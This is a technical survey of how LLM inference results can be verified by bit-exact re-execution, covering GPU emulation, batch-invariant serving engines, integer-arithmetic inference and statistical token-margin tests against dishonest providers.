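*Hawkeye*, a March 2026 paper by Badash, Boneh and colleagues from Pearl Research Labs and Stanford University, includes a sum that shows how much one extra bit can matter. Suppose the accumulator is zero and the four products are 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The 16-bit format FP16 stores 0.001 as roughly 0.0010004, so the exact answer is about 0.0020008.

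The largest exponent is 15, because 65,504 lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. With 24 fractional bits, the A100 can keep multiples of 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. The H100 has one more bit and can keep multiples of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. In those units, the sum looks like this:

| Product | A100, in units of 2⁻⁹ | H100, in units of 2⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 65,504 | 33,538,048 | 67,076,096 |
| 0.0010004 | 0.51, cut to 0 | 1.02, cut to 1 |
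| −65,504 | −33,538,048 | −67,076,096 |
| 0.0010004 | 0.51, cut to 0 | 1.02, cut to 1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **2, or about 0.00195** |

A CPU that adds the same products from left to right in FP32 gets a third answer, about 0.0010. It loses the first 0.001 when adding it to 65,504, but keeps the second because the large numbers have cancelled by then. Badash and colleagues report 0 for the L40S and 0.0020 for the A100. The second figure fits the H100 but is probably a mistake for the A100, since their tests found that the A100 follows the same rules as the L40S and has too few bits to keep the 0.001.

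The total can depend on a product's factors as well as its value. Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of 2⁻²³ to 2.25 on a V100. They got the correct answer, 2.25 + 2⁻²², when the 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but got 2.25 when it was computed as 1 × 2.25. As an input, 2.25 has the form 1.125 × 2¹, and its larger exponent shifts the window up by one bit, which cuts off both small products. An emulator that kept only the value of each product would therefore make mistakes. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an earlier study of the V100, T4 and A100, describes a related effect, in which a sum of this kind can decrease when one of its terms increases.

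These rules also complicate Cankaya's explanation that GPUs produce different results because their architectures differ. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of the L40S and the A100 behave identically on 16-bit inputs, yet the two GPUs were 0.450 apart in Cankaya's 16-bit test. Something else must account for that gap, such as a different choice of kernels.

### Finding the rules and testing them

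All three groups treated the GPU as a black box. To find the order of addition, Xie and colleagues set one input to a very large number, another to its negative, and the rest to the same tiny number. Any tiny number the circuit adds before the large pair cancels is lost, so the output shows how many were added afterwards. By repeating this with the large pair in different positions, they worked out the whole order. To find the precision, they computed −1 + 1 + ε and kept halving ε until it disappeared from the answer.

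The researchers then wrote a software model of each circuit, compared its outputs with the circuit's on random inputs, and corrected the model until the two agreed. Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on more than a million sets of inputs, on seven NVIDIA and two AMD GPUs. Every bit matched, except in the codes some instructions use to label invalid results. Khattak and Mikaitis used up to ten million random inputs, and Badash and colleagues matched 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

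Random tests can't cover every input, because a sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of one gap when a GitHub user reported a mismatch. When the accumulator is zero and every product is extremely small, the exponent in step 2 never falls below −132 on the A100. Badash and colleagues found the same limit, and both groups put it at −133 for the H100. A model's activations are rarely that small, and the agreement between the groups is good reason to trust the rules for ordinary inputs.

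### From one block to a full matrix

A real multiplication chains many blocks together. In Qwen3-4B, the model that Cankaya emulates, each output of the first feed-forward multiplication is a sum of 2,560 products. That takes 320 blocks on an A100 or 160 on an H100, and the result of each block becomes the accumulator for the next. The accumulator helps set the largest exponent, so it affects which bits the next block cuts off. The final result therefore depends on the order of the blocks, though not on the order of the products within each block.

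The hardware fixes part of this order. One A100 instruction covers 16 products and always processes them in two blocks of eight, one after the other. The kernel determines the rest of the order. Cankaya began with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library of matrix kernels, which by default works through the products from first to last. The emulator rounds the FP32 total to BF16 at the same point as the kernel. Cankaya compared the results both before and after this rounding, because rounding could hide a small error in the total.

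PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS instead, which is closed-source, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel it picks for each matrix shape. However, cuBLAS has an interface that returns the kernel it would use for given dimensions, number format and memory layout. Cankaya used it to build a catalogue of kernels for each GPU product, and matched each kernel to one of four orders of addition. The survey takes minutes, because a model's weight matrices have fixed dimensions and only the number of rows varies. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes only a few megabytes.

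The catalogue identifies a kernel but doesn't give the order in which it adds numbers, so the emulator still fails if cuBLAS selects a kernel whose order no one has worked out. A verifier would presumably also need a new catalogue for each cuBLAS version that changes which kernels are selected.

*Hawkeye* does not address this problem. Badash and colleagues write that they need to know only which GPU ran the computation, but they tested their simulator against kernels they had written themselves. To reproduce a cuBLAS multiplication, a verifier also has to know which kernel the library used. Badash and colleagues leave whole models to future work and mention attention as an operation that needs more reverse engineering. Their simulator is also slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

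### Exponentials, normalization and attention

Running a language model also requires exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. NVIDIA GPUs compute these approximately, using special circuits with built-in tables. Cankaya found that the circuits always return the same result for the same input, but that this result can differ from the correctly rounded one by up to two units in the last place (the gap between neighbouring representable numbers). There are only about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs, so Cankaya ran all of them through the real hardware and stored the results. The table for the exponential takes up 4 GB. Making such a table requires a genuine GPU, but the verifier can then work without one.

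The results of other functions depend on software. Models mark each token's position with sines and cosines, which NVIDIA's math library computes slightly differently from the standard CPU library. Before each block, Qwen3-4B also applies RMSNorm, which divides the activations by the square root of their average square. To match it, Cankaya had to copy the order in which PyTorch's threads combine their partial sums, and this order changes between PyTorch versions. The compiler also replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, which can round differently.

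Attention was the hardest part. For each token, the model computes a score sⱼ for every token j that it can look back to, and then takes a weighted average of their stored values vⱼ. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, scales the scores so that the weights are proportional to powers of two. It subtracts the largest score from all the others to avoid enormous numbers. But it reads the tokens in blocks and cannot know the largest score in advance, so it keeps a running maximum m, a running sum of weights l and a running output O. After each block, it updates them:

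m′ = the larger of m and the highest score in the block

l′ = 2^(m − m′) · l + Σ 2^(sⱼ − m′)

O′ = 2^(m − m′) · O + Σ 2^(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

At the end, it divides O by l. The block size affects the result only because the GPU rounds at every update, so the emulator has to use the same blocks in the same order. The running output is also the accumulator for a tensor-core multiplication, so its magnitude affects how many bits of the new products are kept.

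The compiler also merges the multiplication that rescales l with the first addition that follows into a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, the product 1.11 × 1.11 is 1.2321, and adding 0.0034 gives 1.2355, which rounds to 1.24. Rounding the product to 1.23 before adding gives 1.2334, which rounds to 1.23. Cankaya's emulator does this step in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds once at the end.

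### Results on Qwen3-4B

Cankaya mostly tested the emulator on one block at a time. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched CUTLASS exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, both in the stored BF16 results and in the FP32 totals before rounding. The comparison covered the output of every intermediate operation, about 370 million numbers for 8,000 tokens. For the attention block, tested on an A100 with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million numbers compared matched. The paper lists no attention results for other GPUs.

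An emulator that matches CUTLASS may still differ from the model as people usually run it. The next table compares the emulator, following the CUTLASS order, with an ordinary run through cuBLAS. It shows the share of numbers that differed after the down projection (the last multiplication in the feed-forward block) and at the end of the block.

| GPU and prompt length | Down projection | End of block |
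|---|---|---|
| A100, 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| H100, 256 tokens | 0.47% | 0.09% |
| H100, 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| L40, 256 tokens | 71.0% | 42.1% |
| L40, 8,000 tokens | 37.6% | 16.7% |

The differences were typically one or two units in the last place. Each row compares two libraries on the same GPU, so the differences come from the kernel alone. With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS exactly on the A100 and the L40S at 100, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Cankaya lists no such result for the L40.

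On the H100, the emulator matched cuBLAS at the three longer lengths, but at 100 tokens it got 37.9% of the down projection's outputs wrong. For that shape, cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet, whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. An H100 in confidential computing mode, a security setting that protects data on the GPU from the machine's operator, gave the same results.

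Cankaya also ran the whole model on an A100, from the first layer through all 36 blocks to the logits, and found no differences. The paper gives the length of this test as "seq=32,250", which almost certainly means two prompts, of 32 and 250 tokens, rather than one of 32,250. The same table writes 4,000 without a comma and includes 250 among its other lengths, and the longest prompt in the other emulator tests is 8,000 tokens. This result is good evidence that if each block is reproduced exactly, the whole model is too, but only for short prompts on one type of GPU.

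### What the emulator has not reproduced

Cankaya reports emulator results only for prefill. The paper's decode experiments re-ran the model on real GPUs. The H100 failure could affect much of the text a server generates, although Cankaya calls it an edge case because cuBLAS picks nvjet kernels mainly for prompts below 250 tokens. In decode, the matrices have one row per request, so a batch of 100 requests produces the same shapes as a 100-token prompt. Researchers could work out the nvjet kernels by the same methods they used on tensor cores, or a prover could agree to use CUTLASS, which the emulator matched at every length. The attention code for decode would still need its own emulation, since it often divides the work differently from the prefill code.

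The software also does not emulate tensor parallelism. To do so, it would have to add the partial results from several GPUs in the right order. This limitation matters in practice because large models usually need several GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, are another gap. Cankaya read the Hugging Face Transformers code for one such model and found only operations that the emulator already handles, so extending it to these models is plausible. The router, which chooses the experts, consists of a matrix multiplication, a softmax, a sort and a division, and each expert is an ordinary feed-forward block. But vLLM combines the experts' work in a single fused kernel, and its rounding is uncertain until someone tests it.

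The reported results also cover only BF16, while many vendors serve models in 8 or 4 bits. The hardware models of Xie and colleagues include these smaller formats, so much of the groundwork exists. However, the GPU and the number format may not be enough to determine how the arithmetic is done. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100 can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers in two ways. One instruction converts them to FP16 and uses the 16-bit circuits, while another uses dedicated circuits that keep only 13 fractional bits. An emulator would need to be told which instruction the kernel used.

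Emulation is harder to maintain than replay on a real GPU, where a verifier only has to install each new version of the software. An emulator needs new code whenever an update changes the order in which numbers are added or the way the compiler merges two operations. Cankaya's emulated attention kernel, for example, reproduces one release, FlashAttention 2.8.3.

Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware but expects the method to work on other hardware. The AMD chips that Xie and colleagues studied follow different rules. For 16-bit inputs, the MI250X adds the products in pairs with ordinary FP32 additions and treats extremely small numbers as zero. The newer MI300X aligns and truncates the products much as NVIDIA's chips do, but it adds the accumulator in a separate step that rounds down, so its errors tend to be negative. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (September 2026) provides software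 models for three generations of AMD's data-centre chips. To emulate a language model running on these chips, someone would still have to work out which kernels AMD's libraries choose, how those kernels order their sums, and how the chips compute exponentials and square roots.

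## The case for engines whose output does not depend on server load

To replay a run exactly, on a GPU or in an emulator, a verifier has to know how many requests the server was handling at each step. An operator could remove that need by running an engine in which the load makes no difference. Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

The prompt is x, the seed is s, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, meaning the engine version, the GPU type and how the model is divided among GPUs. T is a short list of settings that the operator fixes before serving. B covers everything that changes with the load, including the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them and the contents of the prefix cache. The engine is batch-invariant if changing B alone never changes any bit of y.

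If an engine's output does not depend on server load, a verifier can rerun a single request alone, with the same M, D and T, and check whether the bits match. The prover doesn't have to log the load, but a match gives no information about the batch size. The main doubts are how much this independence from load slows the server and whether existing engines fully achieve it.

### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

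Thinking Machines Lab made the case for engines whose output does not depend on server load in September 2025, with an experiment on 1,000 greedy replies. Its kernels made the replies identical by adding up the numbers for each token in the same order at any batch size. Only three operations in the forward pass needed new kernels, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers.

Normalization was the easiest. Each GPU core handles whole rows, so extra rows just wait until a core is free. When there are fewer rows than cores, some cores sit idle. The lab accepted this because small batches finish quickly anyway.

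For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every shape. This rules out split-K and the smaller tensor-core instructions that a library would normally choose for a small batch. The lab estimated the performance loss at about 20% compared with cuBLAS.

Attention was harder, because a server decoding long conversations has to split each sum to keep its cores busy. Suppose a kernel always splits the sum into four equal groups. When the engine decodes token 600 by itself, each group contains 150 tokens. But when it processes the same token as part of a 1,000-token prompt, each group contains 250, so the sum for token 600 is split into groups of 250, 250 and 100. The lab kept the group size constant instead of the number of groups. With groups of 256, the sum for token 600 is split into 256, 256 and 88 tokens in both cases. The engine also has to put new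 keys and values into the cache before attention starts, because summing the cached and new tokens separately would create a group boundary wherever the cache ended.

To measure the overall slowdown, the lab ran Qwen3-8B on a server with one GPU and sent it 1,000 requests, generating about 100 tokens for each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 with a better attention kernel, and the lab had made little effort to optimize it.

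Operators have a reason besides verification to want this property. In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another computes their probabilities to update the model. If the two programs round differently, training can fail. In the lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through unless the lab applied a correction or made the two programs match bit for bit. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose AIME'24 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5% with standard software, while training stayed stable when the two programs' results matched bit for bit.

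### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

SGLang announced a deterministic mode twelve days after the lab's post, and vLLM later added a batch-invariant mode. Both use one conservative kernel for each operation. They never split the attention sum, they keep the same settings for every mixture-of-experts layer, and they add the partial results from several GPUs in a fixed tree.

The slowdown can be large. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the lab's matrix kernel on one of the shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. The kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS, a much bigger gap than the lab's 20%. SGLang's deterministic mode also processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second. The mode applies to the whole batch, so one request that needs it slows the others too. In one example, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens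 per second, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed one decode step for 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds in standard vLLM and 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Some of these figures are already out of date. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode, more than twice the 2.15 seconds in its standard mode. In a similar test with a 2026 version of SGLang, Xin and colleagues found the deterministic mode only 39–49% slower than the standard one. They used a faster version of the H100, but the software had also improved, with the newer deterministic mode running 1.76 times as fast as the old one on the same test.

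A batch-invariant engine can use more than one kernel for the same operation. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its V4 models, and *Vosti* describes the two that handle attention in decode. One gives each sequence to a single core and runs when there are enough sequences to occupy the whole GPU. The other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing any bit of the output. However, someone has to design such a pair by hand for each operation and type of GPU.

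### Fixing the choice among fast kernels

Detent, which Xin and colleagues introduced in November 2026, avoids most of that work. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, provided that their settings stay the same. The bits change because the engine looks at the batch when it chooses a kernel and its settings. Xin and colleagues express this as a rule:

batch-invariant kernels + batch-invariant selection → batch-invariant output

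The user has to supply kernels that meet the first condition, and Detent takes care of the second in four steps:

1. A developer writes the engine's selection rules as a short program in a restricted form of Python, marking the inputs that depend on the batch.
2. A solver works out which values in the program depend on which others. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the program contains 8,076 values and makes 26 choices, only three of which depend on the batch.
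3. The solver finds the smallest set of values that would cut every path from the batch to a choice if they were constant. Xin and colleagues call these values pins.
4. A tuner picks a constant for each pin, looking for the fastest combination for the traffic the operator expects.

A few pins can be enough even when many choices depend on the batch. In the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 choices depend on it, and three pins cover them all. Fourteen of the 16 follow from a single value, the token count that the engine uses to look up its settings in a table.

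The tuner saves time by choosing settings for each group of kernels separately. Kernels from different groups normally run one after another, so the total time is roughly the sum of their times, and the best setting for one group doesn't depend on the others. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduces the search from 1,607,040 combinations to 3,020, and the tuner measured 76 of those. Tuning takes about 10 to 20 minutes for each kind of traffic. The chosen constants make up most of T in the formula above, and they don't change while the server runs.

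Xin and colleagues tested Detent in vLLM and SGLang with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, running each model on four H100s. They ran a request in one batch, then ran it again after changing the other requests, its position in the batch or the amount of its prompt already in the cache, and compared the log-probabilities of the first 16 output tokens. In SGLang, Detent passed all 26 tests, while the standard engine failed nine with Llama and five with Qwen. Averaged over each type of traffic, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines. The engines' built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard engines.

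The top of that second range overstates how slow the built-in deterministic modes are. In the worst cases, requests arrived faster than the slower engine could handle them, so the queue kept growing and most of the measured time was spent waiting. Xin and colleagues also ran each engine at a load it could sustain. In the two cases they describe, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's overhead is small enough to weaken the main practical argument for recording batch sizes instead.

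Detent's speed depends on predicting the traffic. With default constants, it was up to 233% slower than with tuned ones. When Qwen3-30B-A3B served long documents with constants chosen for short chats, it took 4.17 times as long per token, and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. An operator whose traffic changes has to retune the constants and make sure no batch mixes old and new ones.

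A verifier also has to know the constants. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, changing the server load changed the standard engine's text for 790 of 1,319 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent gave the same text at two loads, but its text could differ at a third, where the tuner had chosen to split the attention sum. Detent's accuracy differed from that of SGLang's deterministic mode by −0.15 to +0.53 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

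Detent doesn't cover every model format. Some 8-bit formats set one scale for the whole batch, which causes the same problem as dynamic quantization did in the embedding-model experiment. No choice of kernel can fix this, so the engine has to use either a separate scale for each token or a constant scale. Detent's guarantee also holds only within a single deployment with a fixed number of GPUs.

### Fixing the shape of the batch

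Three other systems keep the standard kernels and control the batches that those kernels receive. They rely on a weaker property than batch invariance. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes n rows, X its input, and P any reordering of the rows. Zhao and colleagues call the kernel position-invariant if

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X)

In most standard kernels, moving a row to a different position in a batch of the same size doesn't change its result. If every batch that affects the final answer has the same size, the answer no longer depends on server load.

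LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual way, with batches of any size, and then checks them. After a fixed number of tokens, typically 32 or 64, it runs them through the model again in a single pass of constant shape. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, adds the checking pass's token for that position, and discards the rest. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, since they can differ even when the tokens match. Mismatches are uncommon, and more than half of the requests that Gond and colleagues tested finished without one.

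CoRun processes each prompt alone. During decode, it always fills the batch to 256 requests, using dummy tokens for the empty slots. BlockLock (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes several prompts together, but pads them to a fixed width and keeps the number of requests constant.

Each group reports a large gain over an existing deterministic mode:

| System | Compared with | Test | Result |
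|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | SGLang 0.5.3rc0, deterministic | Llama-3.1-8B, with 10% of requests needing determinism | up to 48% more tokens per second |
| CoRun | vLLM 0.25.0, batch-invariant | three large models, up to 256 requests at once | 15–324% more tokens per second |
| BlockLock | vLLM, batch-invariant | Qwen3-8B and 14B, four requests at once | 53.5–55.0% less time |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the engines, models and loads all differ. Direct comparisons also depend heavily on the conditions. Qi and colleagues found their own imitation of CoRun more than three times as slow as BlockLock, but they kept CoRun's 256 places while serving only four requests. Zhao and colleagues designed CoRun for busy servers and report that, with a single active request, it becomes slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padding exceeds 64 places.

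Xin and colleagues ported LLM-42 to their newer version of SGLang to compare it with Detent. Even when only 2% of requests needed determinism, LLM-42's median response time was 1.15 to 1.20 times Detent's, and at 100% it was 3.9 to 5.1 times. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly ahead when at most 20% of requests needed determinism. A weakness of the comparison is that the ported version failed an accuracy check that Xin and colleagues had specified in advance, and they changed the check after seeing the data. They say the original check measured LLM-42 against SGLang's deterministic mode, which had become much faster. In a direct comparison, the ported version's throughput was within about 1% of the original's.

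LLM-42's main attraction is that it adds no overhead to ordinary requests, which suits a customer who only occasionally asks for a reproducible answer. It is less useful for random audits of everything a server does, because the prover can't know in advance which requests the verifier will pick and would have to make all of them deterministic.

A verifier also has to reproduce the fixed shapes. BlockLock, for instance, doesn't guarantee identical bits across different batch sizes, so the verifier would need to know the batch size and width the operator chose. These are constants in the configuration, so the prover can report them once.

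Qi and colleagues also found a component whose results varied between identical runs. On an H100, they repeatedly ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at batch size one, using the default attention code from cuDNN, another NVIDIA library, and got different texts. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens at step 280. Turning that code off made the results identical. They didn't establish what in the library caused the variation. Cankaya found true nondeterminism only in the exllama kernel, so this is a second exception. Neither logging batch sizes nor fixing the batch shape can correct it.

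### Gaps in the deterministic modes

Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a busy server. *Vosti*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Duke University, gives a broader definition of determinism. Take two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler, and let v₁ and v₂ be the sequences of logits and tokens that the engine produces for them. The engine is deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment,

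v₁ is a prefix of v₂, or v₂ is a prefix of v₁

whatever else the engine was doing. The definition uses prefixes because one run may have got further than the other, and the two must agree bit for bit as far as both have gone. An engine can satisfy this definition and still be wrong. One that always returned zeros would pass.

The researchers tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 against this definition, with the same four kinds of variation they had applied to the standard modes. On Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of SGLang's matched in every comparison. The exception was SGLang with attention code written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. It matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, and 13 of 14 with a prefix cache. On Gemma 3 4B, every configuration had mismatches of every kind:

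| Deterministic mode and attention code | Different batch | Prompt split differently | Prefill instead of decode | Prefix cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

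Some of the mismatches have known causes. Certain layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 uses the length of the longest sequence in the batch to determine whether to apply the window, and this affects how it divides the work. One long request can therefore change the bits of shorter ones. SGLang's Triton code uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains why prefill and decode almost never agreed on either model.

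The first column shows failures of batch invariance itself, which the modes are meant to provide, though the paper doesn't call these results bugs because many users need only part of the full definition. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so reliability seems to depend on the model. An operator can't assume that turning on a mode ensures batch invariance, and for a model like Gemma 3 the prover would still have to record the conditions of each run.

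### Proving that an engine is deterministic

The same researchers built an engine, also called Vosti, and proved that it meets their definition under stated assumptions. The proof covers every situation a server might encounter that meets these assumptions, whereas testing could cover only a sample.

The engine chooses its kernels at startup, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to load. If it has no approved configuration for a case, it stops instead of trying another kernel. It reuses cached results only after checking that the stored tokens match the new prompt exactly, so it can't confuse two prompts that have the same hash.

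The proof has two layers. The upper layer covers the engine's bookkeeping, which is written in Rust and checked with the verification tool Verus. This layer treats each GPU operation as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same input. The central claim is that every key and value in the cache equals, bit for bit, what the engine would get by recomputing that part of the prompt from scratch. The claim holds when the engine starts, because the cache is empty. The proof shows that if the claim holds before a step, it holds afterwards, whether the step adds a request, shares a cached prefix, removes old entries or generates a token. By induction, the claim always holds, so a request's logits depend only on its own tokens.

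The lower layer proves the assumption about GPU operations. For matrix multiplication, an automatic tool compares a kernel's run on a batch of any size with its run on a single row, and shows that a given row goes through the same operations in the same order in both. Attention needs an extra step because a run with more tokens goes through more blocks. The tool shows that the additional blocks, which a given token isn't allowed to see, leave that token's running totals unchanged.

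The result still depends on parts the researchers did not prove correct, including the compiler, the GPU, the tool itself and the connection between the two layers. The attention proof also assumes that no number becomes infinite, which the engine doesn't check while running. To test these assumptions, the researchers made 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, and all 5,488 matched. Some of these compared prefill with decode, so a verifier could run a whole reply through the model at once and still require identical bits.

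On an H200, Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode and finished simulated coding-agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. In those sessions, however, it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both standard engines. It was also slower than both deterministic modes in prefill. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes most of the largest models. The engine has about 14,000 lines of program, and its proof takes about 65,000 more.

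### A service that relies on exact re-execution

EigenAI already sells inference on the principle that anyone can check it by repeating it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the company behind the service, describes the procedure. The customer signs a request that names the model, the exact software package, the GPU type, the driver version and the seed. The operator runs the request, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of both.

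For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs it again and votes on whether the output is identical. If fewer than two thirds agree that it is, the operator loses money it has deposited as a guarantee. With G the operator's gain from cheating, S the deposit and π the chance of a challenge, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − π)G − πS < 0, or π > G/(G + S)

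If the deposit is 99 times the possible gain, challenging just over 1% of results is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This assumes that a challenge always exposes a false result and never rejects an honestly computed one, which is why the company needs exact reproducibility.

The engine extends llama.cpp, an open-source program that is smaller and easier to audit than vLLM. The company added its own matrix kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order and use no atomic operations. It ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two H100 servers, for a total of 10,000 runs, and compared hashes of the logits and tokens. All the hashes matched on the H100s, but none matched between an A100 and an H100, so a committee must use the same type of GPU as the operator. During testing, faulty memory made some results vary until the company turned on error correction.

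Alves and colleagues report a 1.8% increase in latency. That is far below the figures for vLLM and SGLang, but the test used batches of eight, with cuBLAS as the baseline, so it doesn't show how the service would compare with those engines on a busy server. The evidence for batch invariance is also weaker than for Detent or Vosti, because the company varied the batch size by only 20% in each direction, and neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give the same bits even in an ordinary engine.

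### Integer arithmetic

All of these systems control the order in which a GPU adds rounded numbers. Another approach is to use whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Their addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes an engine called tritify that runs entire models this way.

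Tritify converts each weight to an integer between −265,720 and 265,720, with one scale shared across the matrix. It multiplies and adds these integers in 64-bit or 128-bit arithmetic, which can hold the largest totals the models produce. It looks up exponentials in a precomputed table and calculates the square roots in normalization with an integer method. Karim also fixes the rounding rule for every rescaling, because two machines that rounded differently could get different results even without floating-point numbers.

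Such an engine can produce the same output even on different kinds of hardware. A small Qwen model's logits had the same hash on an Apple processor and an AMD one, which use different instruction sets. Karim also divided GLM-4.5-Air, a 107-billion-parameter model, among three machines, and the results matched those from a single machine bit for bit. Someone verifying the engine's output wouldn't need the prover's type of processor or an emulator. The evidence for GPUs is limited to one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip.

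The integer version is a slightly different model from the original. On a 512-token test of the small Qwen model, its most probable token matched the original's at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. A verifier can therefore use it to check a prover that serves the integer version, but not one that serves the original. Speed is also an obstacle. With all its optimizations, tritify took 11.4 seconds to process those 512 tokens, for a model with only half a billion parameters, and Karim claims no speed advantage over ordinary inference. Karim leaves protection against a dishonest server for future work.

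Integer arithmetic also doesn't guarantee batch invariance. Tritify sets the scale for each table of activations from the largest number in it, so requests that shared a table would affect each other's rounding, as with dynamic quantization. Karim's claim avoids this problem because it covers only a fixed input and schedule. A busy server would need a separate scale for each token, as it would with 8-bit floating-point formats.

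## The case for tolerating small differences and testing statistically

To get an exact match, a verifier must know and reproduce the prover's GPU type and software. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this is realistic for most of the market, because real deployments mix GPU types, engines and custom kernels, and a customer may want to compare vendors that share only the model's weights. They agree that a verifier could simply check for equality if everyone ran one engine with batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary.

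A statistical test checks whether the prover's results differ from a re-run by more than rounding in an honest run would explain. The verifier first runs the model on trusted machines, in every set-up it regards as acceptable, and measures how much each set-up's results differ from those of a reference installation. It then computes the same measure, S, for the prover's output and flags the output if S > τ, where the threshold τ is set near the top of the range found on the trusted machines.

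If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can keep its existing software and doesn't have to log batch sizes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning and inference that uses a tolerance so the prover needs no special hardware or software. The verifier re-runs blocks of the computation and compares the relative L2 error with a threshold that depends on the number format.

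### Comparing tokens chosen with the same seed

Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, needs only the text of the reply and the sampling seed. (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference".) The verifier feeds the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model in a single prefill. Because it has the seed, it can add the same Gumbel noise as the prover and compute a score for every possible token at each position:

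zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Let t̂ be the token with the highest score and t* the token that the prover claims to have sampled. The margin between them is

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the two parties chose the same token, the margin is zero. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and three tokens have these scores on the verifier's machine:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Score | Margin if the prover claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
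| A | 4.10 | 1.10 | 5.20 | 0 |
| B | 5.48 | −0.30 | 5.18 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.90 | 0.30 | 2.20 | 3.00 |

The verifier would have chosen A. If the prover claims B, the margin of 0.02 is harmless, because BF16 numbers of this size are about 0.03 apart and a single difference in rounding could put B ahead. If the prover claims C, the result is suspicious, because rounding would have to account for a gap of 3.00.

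One large margin doesn't prove much. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on an H200, about one token in 10,000 had a margin above 1.93, and one in 100,000 had a margin above 4.28, so a margin of 3.00 occasionally occurs in honest runs. It is more common with 4-bit weights, where one token in 1,000 had a margin above 2.69.

The test therefore averages the margins over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few outliers don't dominate. The cap also covers tokens that the verifier's own top-k or top-p filter would have removed, whose margin is otherwise infinite. Honest runs produce some of these tokens too, because rounding can push a token just outside the filter. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made up 0.04% of tokens in the honest run and 0.92% in the run with 4-bit weights. A suitable cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

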